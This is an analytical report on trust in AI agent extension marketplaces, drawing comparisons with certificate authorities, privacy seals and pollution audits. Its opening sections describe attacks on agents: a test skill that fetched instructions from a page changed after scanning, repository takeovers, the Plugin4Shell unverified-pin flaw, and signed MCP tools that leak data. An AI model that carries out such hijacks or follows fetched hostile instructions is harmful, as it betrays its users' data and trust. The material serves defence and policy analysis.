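To give its skill, brand-landingpage, a good reputation, AIR first submitted it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR also promoted it with an Instagram ad. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the content of the outside page. The skill only collected each user's email address.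 By AIR's count, it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the episode from the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and marks which parts came only from AIR. The public records support AIR's account of how the skill got in, but they can't establish how many agents used it. AIR has since written that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which overstates what happened, because the skill only gathered addresses. But AIR could have put other instructions on the page, and the agents would presumably have followed many of them.

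The scanners read the skill correctly, because the outside page was harmless when they ran. A scanner can still detect that a skill fetches instructions from elsewhere, and Anthropic's directory bans such skills. A marketplace that enforced this ban strictly would need to distinguish fetched instructions from ordinary downloads. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 9% of the findings behind false alarms concerned installers or outside code. One concerned the official installation command of a well-known tool, which SkillSpector flagged because somebody might one day compromise the download site. AIR's test shows that this worry is reasonable, but a scanner that acts on it will block many legitimate skills.

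The publisher of the money-radar skill used the same gap for profit. The skill instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's server at every use. By editing that list, the publisher could change what the agent recommended at any time without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

Attackers can also publish a clean skill and later replace the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, covers research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords and keys. One family of copies had 1.7 million downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of victims, since one user may download a skill repeatedly and many copies never run. A daily scan like ClawHub's or OpenAI's could help here because the hostile code is in the published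 files, though it doesn't help with money-radar, whose files stayed the same.

### The repository changes hands

A marketplace often lists a skill by pointing to the publisher's repository. Whoever controls the repository controls what users get, and that may no longer be the skill's author. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports 925 skills already in use whose repositories were taken over, with 134,000 agents affected. The agent count measures reach and doesn't show how many users lost anything.

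Checking the publisher's name gives little protection here. For example, someone who has taken over a GitHub account or domain can pass the MCP Registry's test without lying, and also inherits the approval users originally gave, as Li and colleagues observed.

A signature offers more protection only if the publisher keeps the signing key where a thief who takes over the repository can't reach it, and the agent rejects files signed with any other key. But the more common defence is pinning, in which the marketplace records the hash of the version a reviewer examined and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

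### The agent does not confirm what it installed

In September 2026, AIR reported that this defence had failed in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the version the marketplace had pinned, but none of them checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could send different code instead. The marketplace's record would still show the approved version, and the attacker's code would run on the user's machine with the user's access, without a click.

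AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. AIR's figure of "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not attacked ones, and an attacker first needed control of a repository behind an installed plugin. But pinning was meant to protect against exactly this kind of takeover. Organisations that had reviewed and pinned each plugin were relying on a check that the software never made.

The makers of the agents have to fix this flaw. A marketplace can block one form of the attack by restricting which code-hosting sites it accepts, but this shuts out sites that the agents officially support, and it doesn't protect Gemini CLI, where the flaw takes another form. AIR therefore tells users to update their agents. The missing check is simple in principle. The agent computes the hash of what it downloaded, compares it with the pinned hash and stops if they differ. AIR has a commercial interest in the story, and its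 article notes that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected.

A browser checks on every visit that the server matches its certificate, so the user doesn't have to rely on a record of what the server should be. The user's machine needs to check an extension against its attestation in the same way, because the attested file may not be the one the user has.

### A valid signature on a harmful tool

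Even when the agent installs exactly the version that the publisher signed, that version may contain hostile code, which the signature covers along with the rest. The publisher may have added the hostile code on purpose or included a component that somebody else had compromised.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tool that extracts text from PDFs, much as invoice-reader does. The tool is a local MCP server, so one process on the user's computer handles every request in a session. The agent first gives it a salary sheet and later an invoice, which the tool is allowed to send to an outside text-recognition service. Hidden code in the tool keeps the salary sheet and adds it to the invoice request. The salary data leaves the firm even though the tool's signature is valid and the tool contacts only a permitted address.

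To test various defences, the researchers wrote 52 signed updates with hidden code for five MCP servers, which handled documents, databases, web pages, code checks and email. Every update still did its advertised job. The test computer held documents with labels such as "hr" and "finance", and a policy specified which labels each outside address could receive. The researchers put a random string in each protected document and recorded a leak whenever a string reached an address that the policy didn't allow to receive that document. They ran 51 attacks three times under each defence, for a total of 153 runs per defence.

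| Defence | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 of 153 |
| Signature, plus labels that restrict where a tool's output may go | 108 of 153 |
| Labels, plus limits on which files and addresses the tool can reach | 51 of 153 |
| Labels and limits, with a fresh process for every request | 15 of 153 |
| A clean copy of the tool for every request, with all the request's data | 9 of 153 |
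| A clean copy for each group of destinations, with only the data they may see | 0 of 153 |

The hidden code was responsible in 108 of the 114 runs. In the other six, the agent itself had passed on protected text. The researchers also tested two ways of inspecting the updates before use. After they disguised the hidden code, an automated scan of the files flagged only one of the 52 updates. A short trial run with decoy data flagged 28.

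The last defence in the table, germline execution, is the researchers' own. The system starts the tool once, without any user data. For each request, it works out which documents each destination may receive, groups the destinations with the same permissions, and makes a copy of the tool for each group. Each copy receives only the documents allowed for its group, and the system deletes it afterwards. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the text-recognition service never receives the salary sheet.

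The researchers compared this with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and addresses a tool can use. Its stronger configurations stopped every direct transfer to a forbidden address. No configuration stopped the salary-sheet attack in any of three trials, because that attack used a permitted address. Meta didn't design the software to judge the contents of permitted requests, so the result shows a limit of this kind of defence rather than a fault in the product.

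The zero in the table needs some care because the researchers wrote all the attacks themselves and the test could detect only the strings they had planted. They also prove mathematically that no destination receives data it isn't cleared for, however the tool encodes it. The proof assumes that the operating system and the software that relays requests work correctly, that each copy is properly sealed off, and that the tool holds no user data when it starts. It does not cover signals a tool could send through the timing of its requests.

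The proof also assumes that somebody has labelled the data and decided who may receive what. Somebody at the accountant's firm would have to label the tax returns and the invoices differently before the system could keep them apart. If the text-recognition service were allowed to receive both, the tool could send it both.

The protection seems to add little overhead. A request that needs only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Across 780 calls, four official MCP servers gave the same answers with the protection as without it, except for clock readings. Remote servers are harder to handle because the user's computer can't copy a program running on another machine. For these servers, the system assumes that a reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to see, which blocks some harmless uses.

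Germline execution also deals only with leaks. A tool can delete a client's file, or change the bank account number on a supplier's record, without sending confidential data anywhere. This isolation could let the accountant rely less on an attestor for secrecy, but it doesn't ensure that invoice-reader will enter the right account number.

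## Who pays the attestor and who bears the harm

The accountant needs somebody to examine invoice-reader carefully to find out whether it will enter the right account number, and that costs money. On the web, the website's owner pays the CA. A visitor who is shown a false certificate for the bank may lose a password or savings, but has paid the CA nothing and has probably never heard of it. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) argues that money and trust should flow in the same direction, because people who feel betrayed can then stop paying, which web visitors can't do.

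The website's owner has some leverage over the CA, but little reason to use it to improve security. Any CA can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank that buys from a careful CA is still exposed to a careless one. The bank also can't see how carefully a CA works. One would therefore expect buyers to choose the cheapest and quickest CA, and CAs to check applicants less thoroughly in order to compete. Several researchers blamed such a race to the bottom for the CA breaches of 2011.

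### What certificate buyers paid for

The market looked different when Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues studied it in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*. They used about 1.5 million valid certificates from a December 2010 scan of the web and list prices from February 2013. Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had issued more than three quarters of the certificates. The concentration index in the table is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so a single seller would score 10,000. US competition authorities regarded a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

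| Certificate | Lowest price | Average price | Highest price | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-validated | $0 | $81 | $249 | 3,739 |
| Organisation-validated | $38 | $258 | $1,172 | 2,862 |
| Extended validation | $100 | $622 | $1,520 | 5,343 |

Certificates of the same grade do the same job in a browser, yet the cheaper ones did not always sell well. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of the market leaders' price for extended validation certificates and had about 5% of that market. It did better with its cheap domain-validated certificates, which had 40% of their market, perhaps because it could bundle them with web hosting. The prices date from two years after the market shares and leave out discounts, which could be steep. One reseller charged €12 for a certificate listed at €49. But discounts alone are unlikely to explain price gaps this wide.

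The sellers didn't differ much in speed either, since most promised domain-validated certificates within minutes. Some CAs advertised warranties for visitors who suffered fraud because of a wrongly issued certificate, but Asghari and colleagues found no case of a CA paying out. In a few conversations with the researchers, large customers said they paid more to get help with managing and billing thousands of certificates, and to have a well-known supplier they could defend to their superiors if something went wrong.

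Buyers also wanted a CA that browsers would not drop. In 2011, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, after an intruder obtained false certificates from it. Its customers had about a week to replace tens of thousands of certificates. Intruders had also got into three of the four market leaders, but removing one of those would have cut users off from a large part of the web. The EU's cybersecurity agency suggested that CAs of this size were too large to fail. A cautious buyer therefore had a reason to choose a big CA even after it had been breached. Asghari and colleagues suspected that the breaches had driven customers towards the leaders, though they had no later data to test this.

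Buyers paid for a CA's reputation and continuity rather than for the lowest price or the best security. A CA could have a good reputation and continuity without checking applicants any more carefully.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

High prices and complicated installation also kept many websites from using encryption. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016), a thesis on the first year of Let's Encrypt, attributes the slow spread of encryption to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. By June 2017, it had issued 53% of the valid certificates in one of Google's public logs and 61% of those in a separate internet-wide scan, according to *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem*.

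The commercial CAs survived. The scan found 61.6 million valid certificates, about 24 million of them from CAs other than Let's Encrypt. That is more than the 2013 survey used for comparison found for all CAs together. Much of Let's Encrypt's share must therefore have come from websites that had not bought certificates before.

Let's Encrypt charges no fee, so it loses no income when it turns an applicant away. Its software runs the same check for everyone, so no employee can save time by skipping it. This removes two of the motives for carelessness, but visitors still bear the loss if a check fails. The market has also become more concentrated, and Let's Encrypt now issues more than half of all certificates. *New Directions* adds that the consortium running Let's Encrypt includes major browser makers, which are supposed to supervise CAs, and concludes that these browser makers now supervise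 themselves.

Let's Encrypt can issue certificates for free because each additional domain check costs almost nothing. An attestor could check publishers' names for free too. But reading each new version of an extension such as invoice-reader takes a skilled person's time, and somebody has to pay for that time.

### When careless review pays

Careless review pays when the cost it saves exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss on exposure:

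*C* > *p* × *L*

*C* is what the attestor saves in a year, *p* is the added chance that its carelessness is discovered that year, and *L* is what it then loses in customers, compensation and permission to operate.

Suppose an attestor approves 10,000 skill versions a year. A careful review costs $50 and a quick scan $5, so the attestor saves $450,000 by only scanning. If it has a 5% chance of being exposed and would then lose $4 million, its expected loss is $200,000, so it still comes out $250,000 ahead on average. The figures are invented, but they show how different remedies change the calculation.

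| Change | Cost saved (*C*) | Chance (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Does carelessness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| A public log lets outsiders find bad approvals | $450,000 | 15% | $4 million | $600,000 | No |
| Distrust or liability raises the penalty | $450,000 | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | No |
| Better tools cut a careful review to $20 | $150,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200,000 | No |

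The condition leaves out users' losses. If the attestor's bad approvals cost accountants and their clients $20 million a year, the attestor's calculation doesn't change unless a court, a contract or departing customers make it bear part of that loss. Certificate authorities have commonly disclaimed liability to website visitors.

An attestor also can't lose more than it owns. If the attestor in the example had assets of $1 million, carelessness would be profitable until the chance of exposure reached 45%, however large the fine.

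Size also weakens the penalty because browsers are less likely to drop a large CA. Suppose a small CA's business is worth $5 million and browsers would drop it after 80% of scandals. Its expected loss from a scandal is $4 million. If a large CA's business is worth $100 million but browsers would drop it after only 2% of scandals, its expected loss is $2 million, half the small CA's, even though its business is worth 20 times as much. Browser makers can change this by making removal less disruptive. Google and Mozilla eventually planned to remove Symantec in phases, after it had broken the rules for years.

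When the party under review pays the attestor, carelessness becomes even more attractive, because a lenient attestor may win more customers. That extra income adds to the cost saved on the left side of the condition. We can't tell from the CA record how strong this effect is, because nobody has varied how CAs are paid and measured what happened to their checks. Studies of privacy seals and pollution audits come closer to such a test.

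### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, a website could display a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to assure visitors that it handled their data properly. Both organisations charged the websites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines whether websites with seals deserved more trust than those without.

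A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. To tell them apart, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated software. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. The data covered about 529,000 of the most popular sites.

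Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a rational visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised free gifts, and the address used to test it received 485 emails a week.

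Edelman explains this as adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site that visitors already trust, and a lax certifier approves it. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 on led it to require a change at a member site. The share of untrustworthy members rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006, although this trend rests on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

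BBBOnLine's privacy seal did not have this problem. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. That is too few sites to prove that sealed sites were more trustworthy than others, but it gives no hint that they were less so. BBBOnLine charged the same kind of fee as TRUSTe but had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record on complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. So a seal isn't worthless just because the certified party pays for it. But careful checking was slow, applications piled up, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to newcomers after issuing 631 certificates.

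TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims may be true without contradicting the result, since a site can correct its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails. TRUSTe also pointed out that Maxmoolah and another of Edelman's examples had lost their seals, and Edelman (2006) accepted this.

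A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam, spyware and the like, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman defends the measure as a test of what visitors care about, and visitors probably did think the seal covered such things. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study compares sites that chose to apply with sites that didn't, so it can't show how TRUSTe would have behaved if somebody else had paid.

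### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who paid the auditor. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

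Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of these for new rules, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
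- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to some of these factories, without warning the auditors, to learn how far the ordinary reports were from the truth.

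The auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the central fund paid them, so the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from attracting better auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

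The experiment tested the new rules together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each rule contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements would give auditors no reason to report more accurately, and repeat measurements would be less effective if factories could still dismiss a strict auditor. The accuracy bonus probably helped on its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some false reporting continued, and two years may be too short for auditors to learn how to collude with the engineers who check them.

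Gujarat's regulator acted on the results. Its 2015 guidelines required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a predetermined fee.

### Platforms that want a large catalogue

Most checks on agent extensions today come from the platform or marketplace that lists them. The accountant pays nothing extra for the review and the publisher usually doesn't pay the reviewer, so the problem in Gujarat doesn't arise in the same form. But the platform still has a reason to approve extensions, because an agent that can do more attracts more users. Review also costs more as the catalogue grows. Anthropic verifies the connectors that look most useful rather than the most dangerous, as one would expect from a company that sees review partly as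 a way to improve its product.

A platform's defenders can reply that its reputation is at stake. A company that sells agents to businesses has far more to lose from a scandal than it could save on reviewers, so *L* in the condition is large. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for scans and human review that no law obviously requires.

The difficulty is *p*, because if invoice-reader changes a supplier's account number, the accountant may blame a typing mistake or a forged email and never suspect the skill, let alone the platform that listed it. When outsiders trace the harm, platforms act, as OpenClaw did after Unit 42's report. Edelman found the same pattern at TRUSTe, where proof of violations came from outside complaints. Reputation therefore works best on a platform that lets outsiders inspect what it approved. The CA market also suggests reputation works less well on a company that customers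 can't easily leave.

### Scanner vendors that sell the remedy

The customers of security companies such as AIR and Snyk are often the organisations that would suffer the harm. This is better than having publishers pay, because a customer who is harmed can stop paying. But alarming research also advertises these companies' services, and AIR overstated what its test skill had done.

The vendors can answer that somebody has to pay for the research, and that a vulnerability is real even when the company reporting it has a product to sell. This answer is weaker for figures that only the vendor can verify and for claims about how well its scanner works.

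An organisation that buys protection may tolerate false alarms, but a marketplace loses listings to them, so it has an incentive to pick lenient scanners. ClawHub chooses the scanners that check its own catalogue, much as a factory in Gujarat chose its auditor. There is no evidence that ClawHub has chosen scanners for their leniency, and one of its current scanners, SkillSpector, warns about nearly half of all skills. But ClawHub also decides which findings lead to a block, and users can't tell from a "Pass" how it decides.

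Users could also pay for protection directly. *New Directions* proposes that internet users buy insurance against false certificates, with the insurer vouching for websites and compensating customers it misinforms. *New Directions* concedes that many readers will doubt that users would pay. An accounting firm might pay if the policy covered payments sent to the wrong account, but an insurer would first need to know roughly how often that happens.

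### Publishers who pay for a badge

Suppose a company offers the stranger behind invoice-reader a "reviewed and safe" badge for $200. The company earns the fee from each publisher it approves, and a strict reviewer would soon lose business to a lenient one. Publishers may well be the only people willing to pay, as defenders of paid badges argue. Defenders also argue that the fee keeps criminals away. That fits the low crime rate that Sectigo cited for sites with expensive certificates, but TRUSTe's much higher fees didn't keep out Maxmoolah. A fee deters only publishers who expect to earn less than the fee from the badge.

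The Gujarat rules offer a way for publishers to pay for reviews without influencing them. The platform could collect a flat fee from publishers, assign the reviewer at random and have a second reviewer repeat one review in five. This would work less well than it did for pollution, because hostile skills are rare, whereas so many factories broke the limits that a repeat measurement often exposed a false report. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 skills a year without reading them, and the second reviewer never misses a hostile one. Repeat reviews would have about an 86% chance of exposing the first reviewer within the year if 1% of the skills are hostile, but only about a 27% chance if 0.16% are, the rate in the larger survey that Yang and colleagues cite.

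The platform can raise the chance of catching a careless reviewer by planting its own hostile skills among those awaiting review. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A reviewer who approves everything would fail on the first planted skill. The planted skills would have to resemble real attacks, and the platform would have to keep them from reaching users.

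### Volunteers without a budget

A volunteer who maintains a list of skills takes no fee and gains nothing by approving a bad one. Defenders of community review can fairly add that volunteers care about their standing among other developers and that anyone can check their work. But careful review takes up volunteers' evenings, and they lose little beyond some embarrassment if they approve a harmful skill. The maintainers who accepted AIR's test skill had no evident motive to be lenient, but nobody was paying them to look for less obvious dangers.

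Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, vouches for more than half of the web, but it has paid staff, and software does the checking. A volunteer project can do a similarly narrow check, such as whether a publisher controls a name. To promise that somebody has read each new version of thousands of skills, it would need money to pay reviewers, and the most likely donors are the platforms whose catalogues it would be judging.

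## How browser makers admit, police and remove certificate authorities

Regardless of who pays an attestor, someone else has to decide whether its attestations count. On the web, browser and operating system makers decide this through their root programmes. A CA that browsers reject has almost nothing to sell, so these programmes have power over CAs that website owners and visitors lack.

Very few such programmes exist. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) identified the root stores behind 154 of the 200 most common browser and app versions in a sample of web traffic. All 154 relied on lists from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Google has since built its own list for Chrome and now does much of the work of supervising certificate authorities.

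### Getting into Chrome's root store

The Chrome Root Program (2026), the Google team that manages Chrome's list, applies one general test to every CA: the value of its certificates to Chrome's users must exceed "the risk of their continued inclusion". The team judges value mainly by use, such as whether the CA actively issues website certificates and whether Chrome relies on them. It gives no formula for weighing value against risk. But any CA on the list can sign for any website, so a CA with a hundred customers can do nearly as much damage as one with a million, while offering far less value. In its *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), the team told CAs that it was also applying the test to roots that issue only test certificates.

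Admission takes several steps, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025):

1. The CA enters its root certificate, policies and audit reports in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programmes share.
2. Google's team checks that the entry is complete and meets the minimum requirements.
3. Anyone can comment during a public discussion period.
4. The team reviews the application in detail, including the public comments.
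5. Google decides and informs the CA.

Google promises applicants no timetable and doesn't have to justify its decision. At a minimum, an applicant's root key must be less than five years old, and an independent auditor must confirm that the CA generated and protected it properly. The CA must also have completed at least one full audit before it applies, and it must let software request and renew all the website certificates it issues.

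The other programmes vary in how openly they decide. Purushothaman and colleagues found that Mozilla discussed applications on a public forum, where a government's record on surveillance or human rights could count against its CA. Microsoft published detailed requirements but made the final decision internally, and Apple published the least.

### Common rules and yearly audits

CAs and browser makers write a common rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, through an industry association, the CA/Browser Forum. The rulebook covers, for example, how a CA must check control of a domain and how long a certificate may last. The rules keep getting stricter. *Reflections on 2025 and Areas of Focus for 2026* (Wilson, 2025), a review by the manager of Mozilla's root programme, lists several changes for 2026. For example, website certificates may last no more than 200 days, and by December a CA must repeat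 its domain check from five remote points on the internet, which makes the check harder to fool by diverting traffic in one place.

Grindal (2024) describes this arrangement as private companies producing a public good, because everyone who uses the web benefits from reliable certificates. CAs need browsers to accept their certificates, and browsers need CAs to issue them, so both sides have reason to cooperate. No member, including Google, can grant an exception to the Baseline Requirements. But a root programme can add stricter rules, which CAs must follow to stay in its store.

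An auditor must examine every CA in Chrome's store at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. The auditors, who include large accounting firms such as EY and PwC, follow either the WebTrust criteria or a European equivalent. The CA chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Nobody has run a similar experiment on CA audits, so it is unclear how much this arrangement weakens them.

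Google also doesn't let a buyer automatically inherit a CA's place in the store. The CA must normally give at least 30 days' notice of a sale, and Google can require a new application. This matters because, as Ma and colleagues recount, the Chinese CA WoSign once secretly bought another CA, StartCom. Agent extensions have no comparable rule for when a skill's repository changes hands.

### One purpose per root and two roots per CA

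Many CAs have used a single root for several purposes, including website certificates, signed email and signed software. The Baseline Requirements cover only the website certificates, and different rules apply to the rest. Problems under a mixed root are also harder to fix, because revoking an intermediate certificate for the sake of browsers can interrupt an unrelated email or signing service.

Google therefore requires every root in Chrome's store to serve websites only. It began applying this rule to existing roots on 15 June 2026. If Google finds a violation, Chrome will stop trusting new certificates from that root 90 days later.

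From 15 September 2027, Chrome's store will also hold at most two roots per CA, apart from those it is phasing out and occasional temporary exceptions. DigiCert (2026), one of the largest CAs, has chosen its two and plans to start issuing from them by default on 12 November 2026, four weeks later than it first intended. Most of its customers don't need to do anything, but those whose software accepts only a particular older root have to change the software before then, or their services may stop working.

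CAs have some influence on these rules. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, Google first proposed to remove roots seven years after their inclusion, but extended the limit to 15 years after hearing from CAs and studying usage data. The final limit runs from the creation of the key. Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for roots used for website certificates.

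The use of single-purpose roots suggests that an agent platform should approve an attestor separately for each kind of claim. A company that checks publishers' names reliably may know little about reviewing code.

### Public reports of broken rules

A CA that breaks a rule must report it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, even if it thinks the breach was harmless. It has 72 hours to file a preliminary report and 14 days to file a full one. The full report gives a timeline, the cause and the corrective steps, with a deadline for each step. Anyone can then ask questions.

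*Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), a report that a Spanish CA filed about itself, shows how much this process reveals. On 10 July 2026, Google told Firmaprofesional that six of its intermediate certificates broke the single-purpose rule. The CA filed its preliminary report within three days and identified a seventh certificate that Google hadn't listed. The CA's timeline records that it had twice confirmed to Google that it understood the policy and meant to comply, and had left three other messages from Google unanswered. It had planned to move to newer roots, but nobody had tied the plan to Google's deadline.

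Firmaprofesional decided not to contest its removal. It moved its website certificate business to DigiCert's platform and accepted a cut-off date of 30 September. When it stopped issuing from the old root, 948 of its website certificates were still valid, and Chrome would trust them until they expired.

The questioning can last much longer. In March, Wilson (2026) listed a report about delayed revocation at Microsoft's own CA that had been open for ten months and drawn 190 comments. CAs told Mozilla at a roundtable that they weren't sure how to answer some questions, such as rhetorical or anonymous ones. That is a fair complaint, but a careless CA also finds it harder to give a vague explanation when other CAs and independent engineers can challenge it.

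In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Wilson also examined the causes behind 141 reports from those two months. Often a CA had published wrong or late information about itself, such as a web address in the shared database that didn't match the one in its certificates. In other cases, the CA had written a rule into its policy but not into the software that issued certificates. Few incidents involved weak cryptography or recklessness. Wilson used AI to analyse the reports and help draft the review. The review covered only compliance reports. Mozilla handles security vulnerabilities in a separate part of the tracker, so the review can't show that vulnerabilities were rare.

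### Removing a CA without breaking its customers' websites

Google can block a CA's keys at once if attackers could use them, as it did in October 2026 when a researcher showed that outsiders could work out eight of eMudhra's private keys. But most CAs that browser makers remove have broken rules without causing an emergency, and blocking all their certificates overnight would hurt thousands of websites that did nothing wrong.

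Google now usually sets a cut-off date instead. Certificates from before that date work until they expire, while later ones trigger a full-page warning. Chrome determines a certificate's date from its timestamp in a public log, because a CA could backdate the certificate itself, as WoSign did to get around an earlier deadline.

| CA | Google's public announcement | Cut-off for new certificates | Older certificates |
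|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | September 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Rejected in two stages during 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Valid until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Valid until they expired |

#### Symantec, 2017–18

The Symantec case tested whether browsers could remove a CA that much of the web depended on. Symantec had about 30% of the market, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). Google found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about the problem, as quoted in gHacks' *Google: timeline for distrusting all Symantec Certificates in Chrome*. Google alleged that Symantec had improperly issued 30,000 certificates, but Symantec considered only 127 suspicious.

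After months of public debate, Google settled on a gradual removal, which it described in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Symantec could keep issuing certificates for a time through new infrastructure that another company operated, but Chrome would not trust any that Symantec's own systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains. It would reject the remaining certificates from Symantec's own systems in October. Google had first proposed to reject the older certificates in August 2017, so the debate gave their owners about eight more months.

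Google warned in *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) that the websites of customers who missed these dates would no longer load properly in Chrome. The removal also affected certificates sold under Symantec's other brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a 30% stake. Browser makers could therefore remove even a market leader, although this took more than a year from the agreed plan to the last step.

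#### Entrust, 2024

Dickson (2024) announced Entrust's removal on Google's behalf in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, citing a pattern of failures that went back more than six years rather than a single disaster. Entrust had broken the Baseline Requirements repeatedly, in some cases deliberately. It had filed late and incomplete incident reports, made promises it didn't keep and often blamed others.

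Google gave Entrust two chances to explain itself. The first report fell short, and Google considered the second only superficially better, with much the same promises. Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome's Root Store will Affect the Internet* gives the first cut-off as 31 October 2024, which Google later moved to 11 November to match a new Chrome release. Website owners therefore had four and a half months' notice, and they needed a different CA only when they next renewed their certificates.

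#### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

The Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock received only two months' notice. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Unlike the Entrust notice, it doesn't list the individual incidents, so outsiders have to look them up in Bugzilla. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post about the decision, argues that repeated failures often begin with shallow explanations. For example, a CA reports that a reviewer missed something, doesn't find out why, and later makes the same mistake.

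After the removal, companies could still use the certificates on their internal networks by installing the affected roots themselves. Chrome on iPhones didn't apply the cut-off, because Apple doesn't allow Chrome to use its own root store there. Both CAs remained under public scrutiny. In March 2026, Netlock still had five open reports in Bugzilla, including one about failing to respond to a report within 72 hours.

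### How often removals happen

Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* counts 16 cases in which browsers stopped trusting a certificate authority. An earlier list in Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* begins with the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar. If the later count also starts there, browsers have removed about one certificate authority a year.

Few of the removals resulted from hacking. The Observatory attributes 14 of the 16 to failures in compliance operations, a broad category that includes both negligence and deliberate evasion. In ten cases, the CA already had a documented pattern of incidents. The median time from a CA's first recorded incident to its removal was 3.2 years, so some of the evidence was public long before the browser makers acted. However, patterns are easier to see afterwards, and many CAs with recorded incidents have not been removed.

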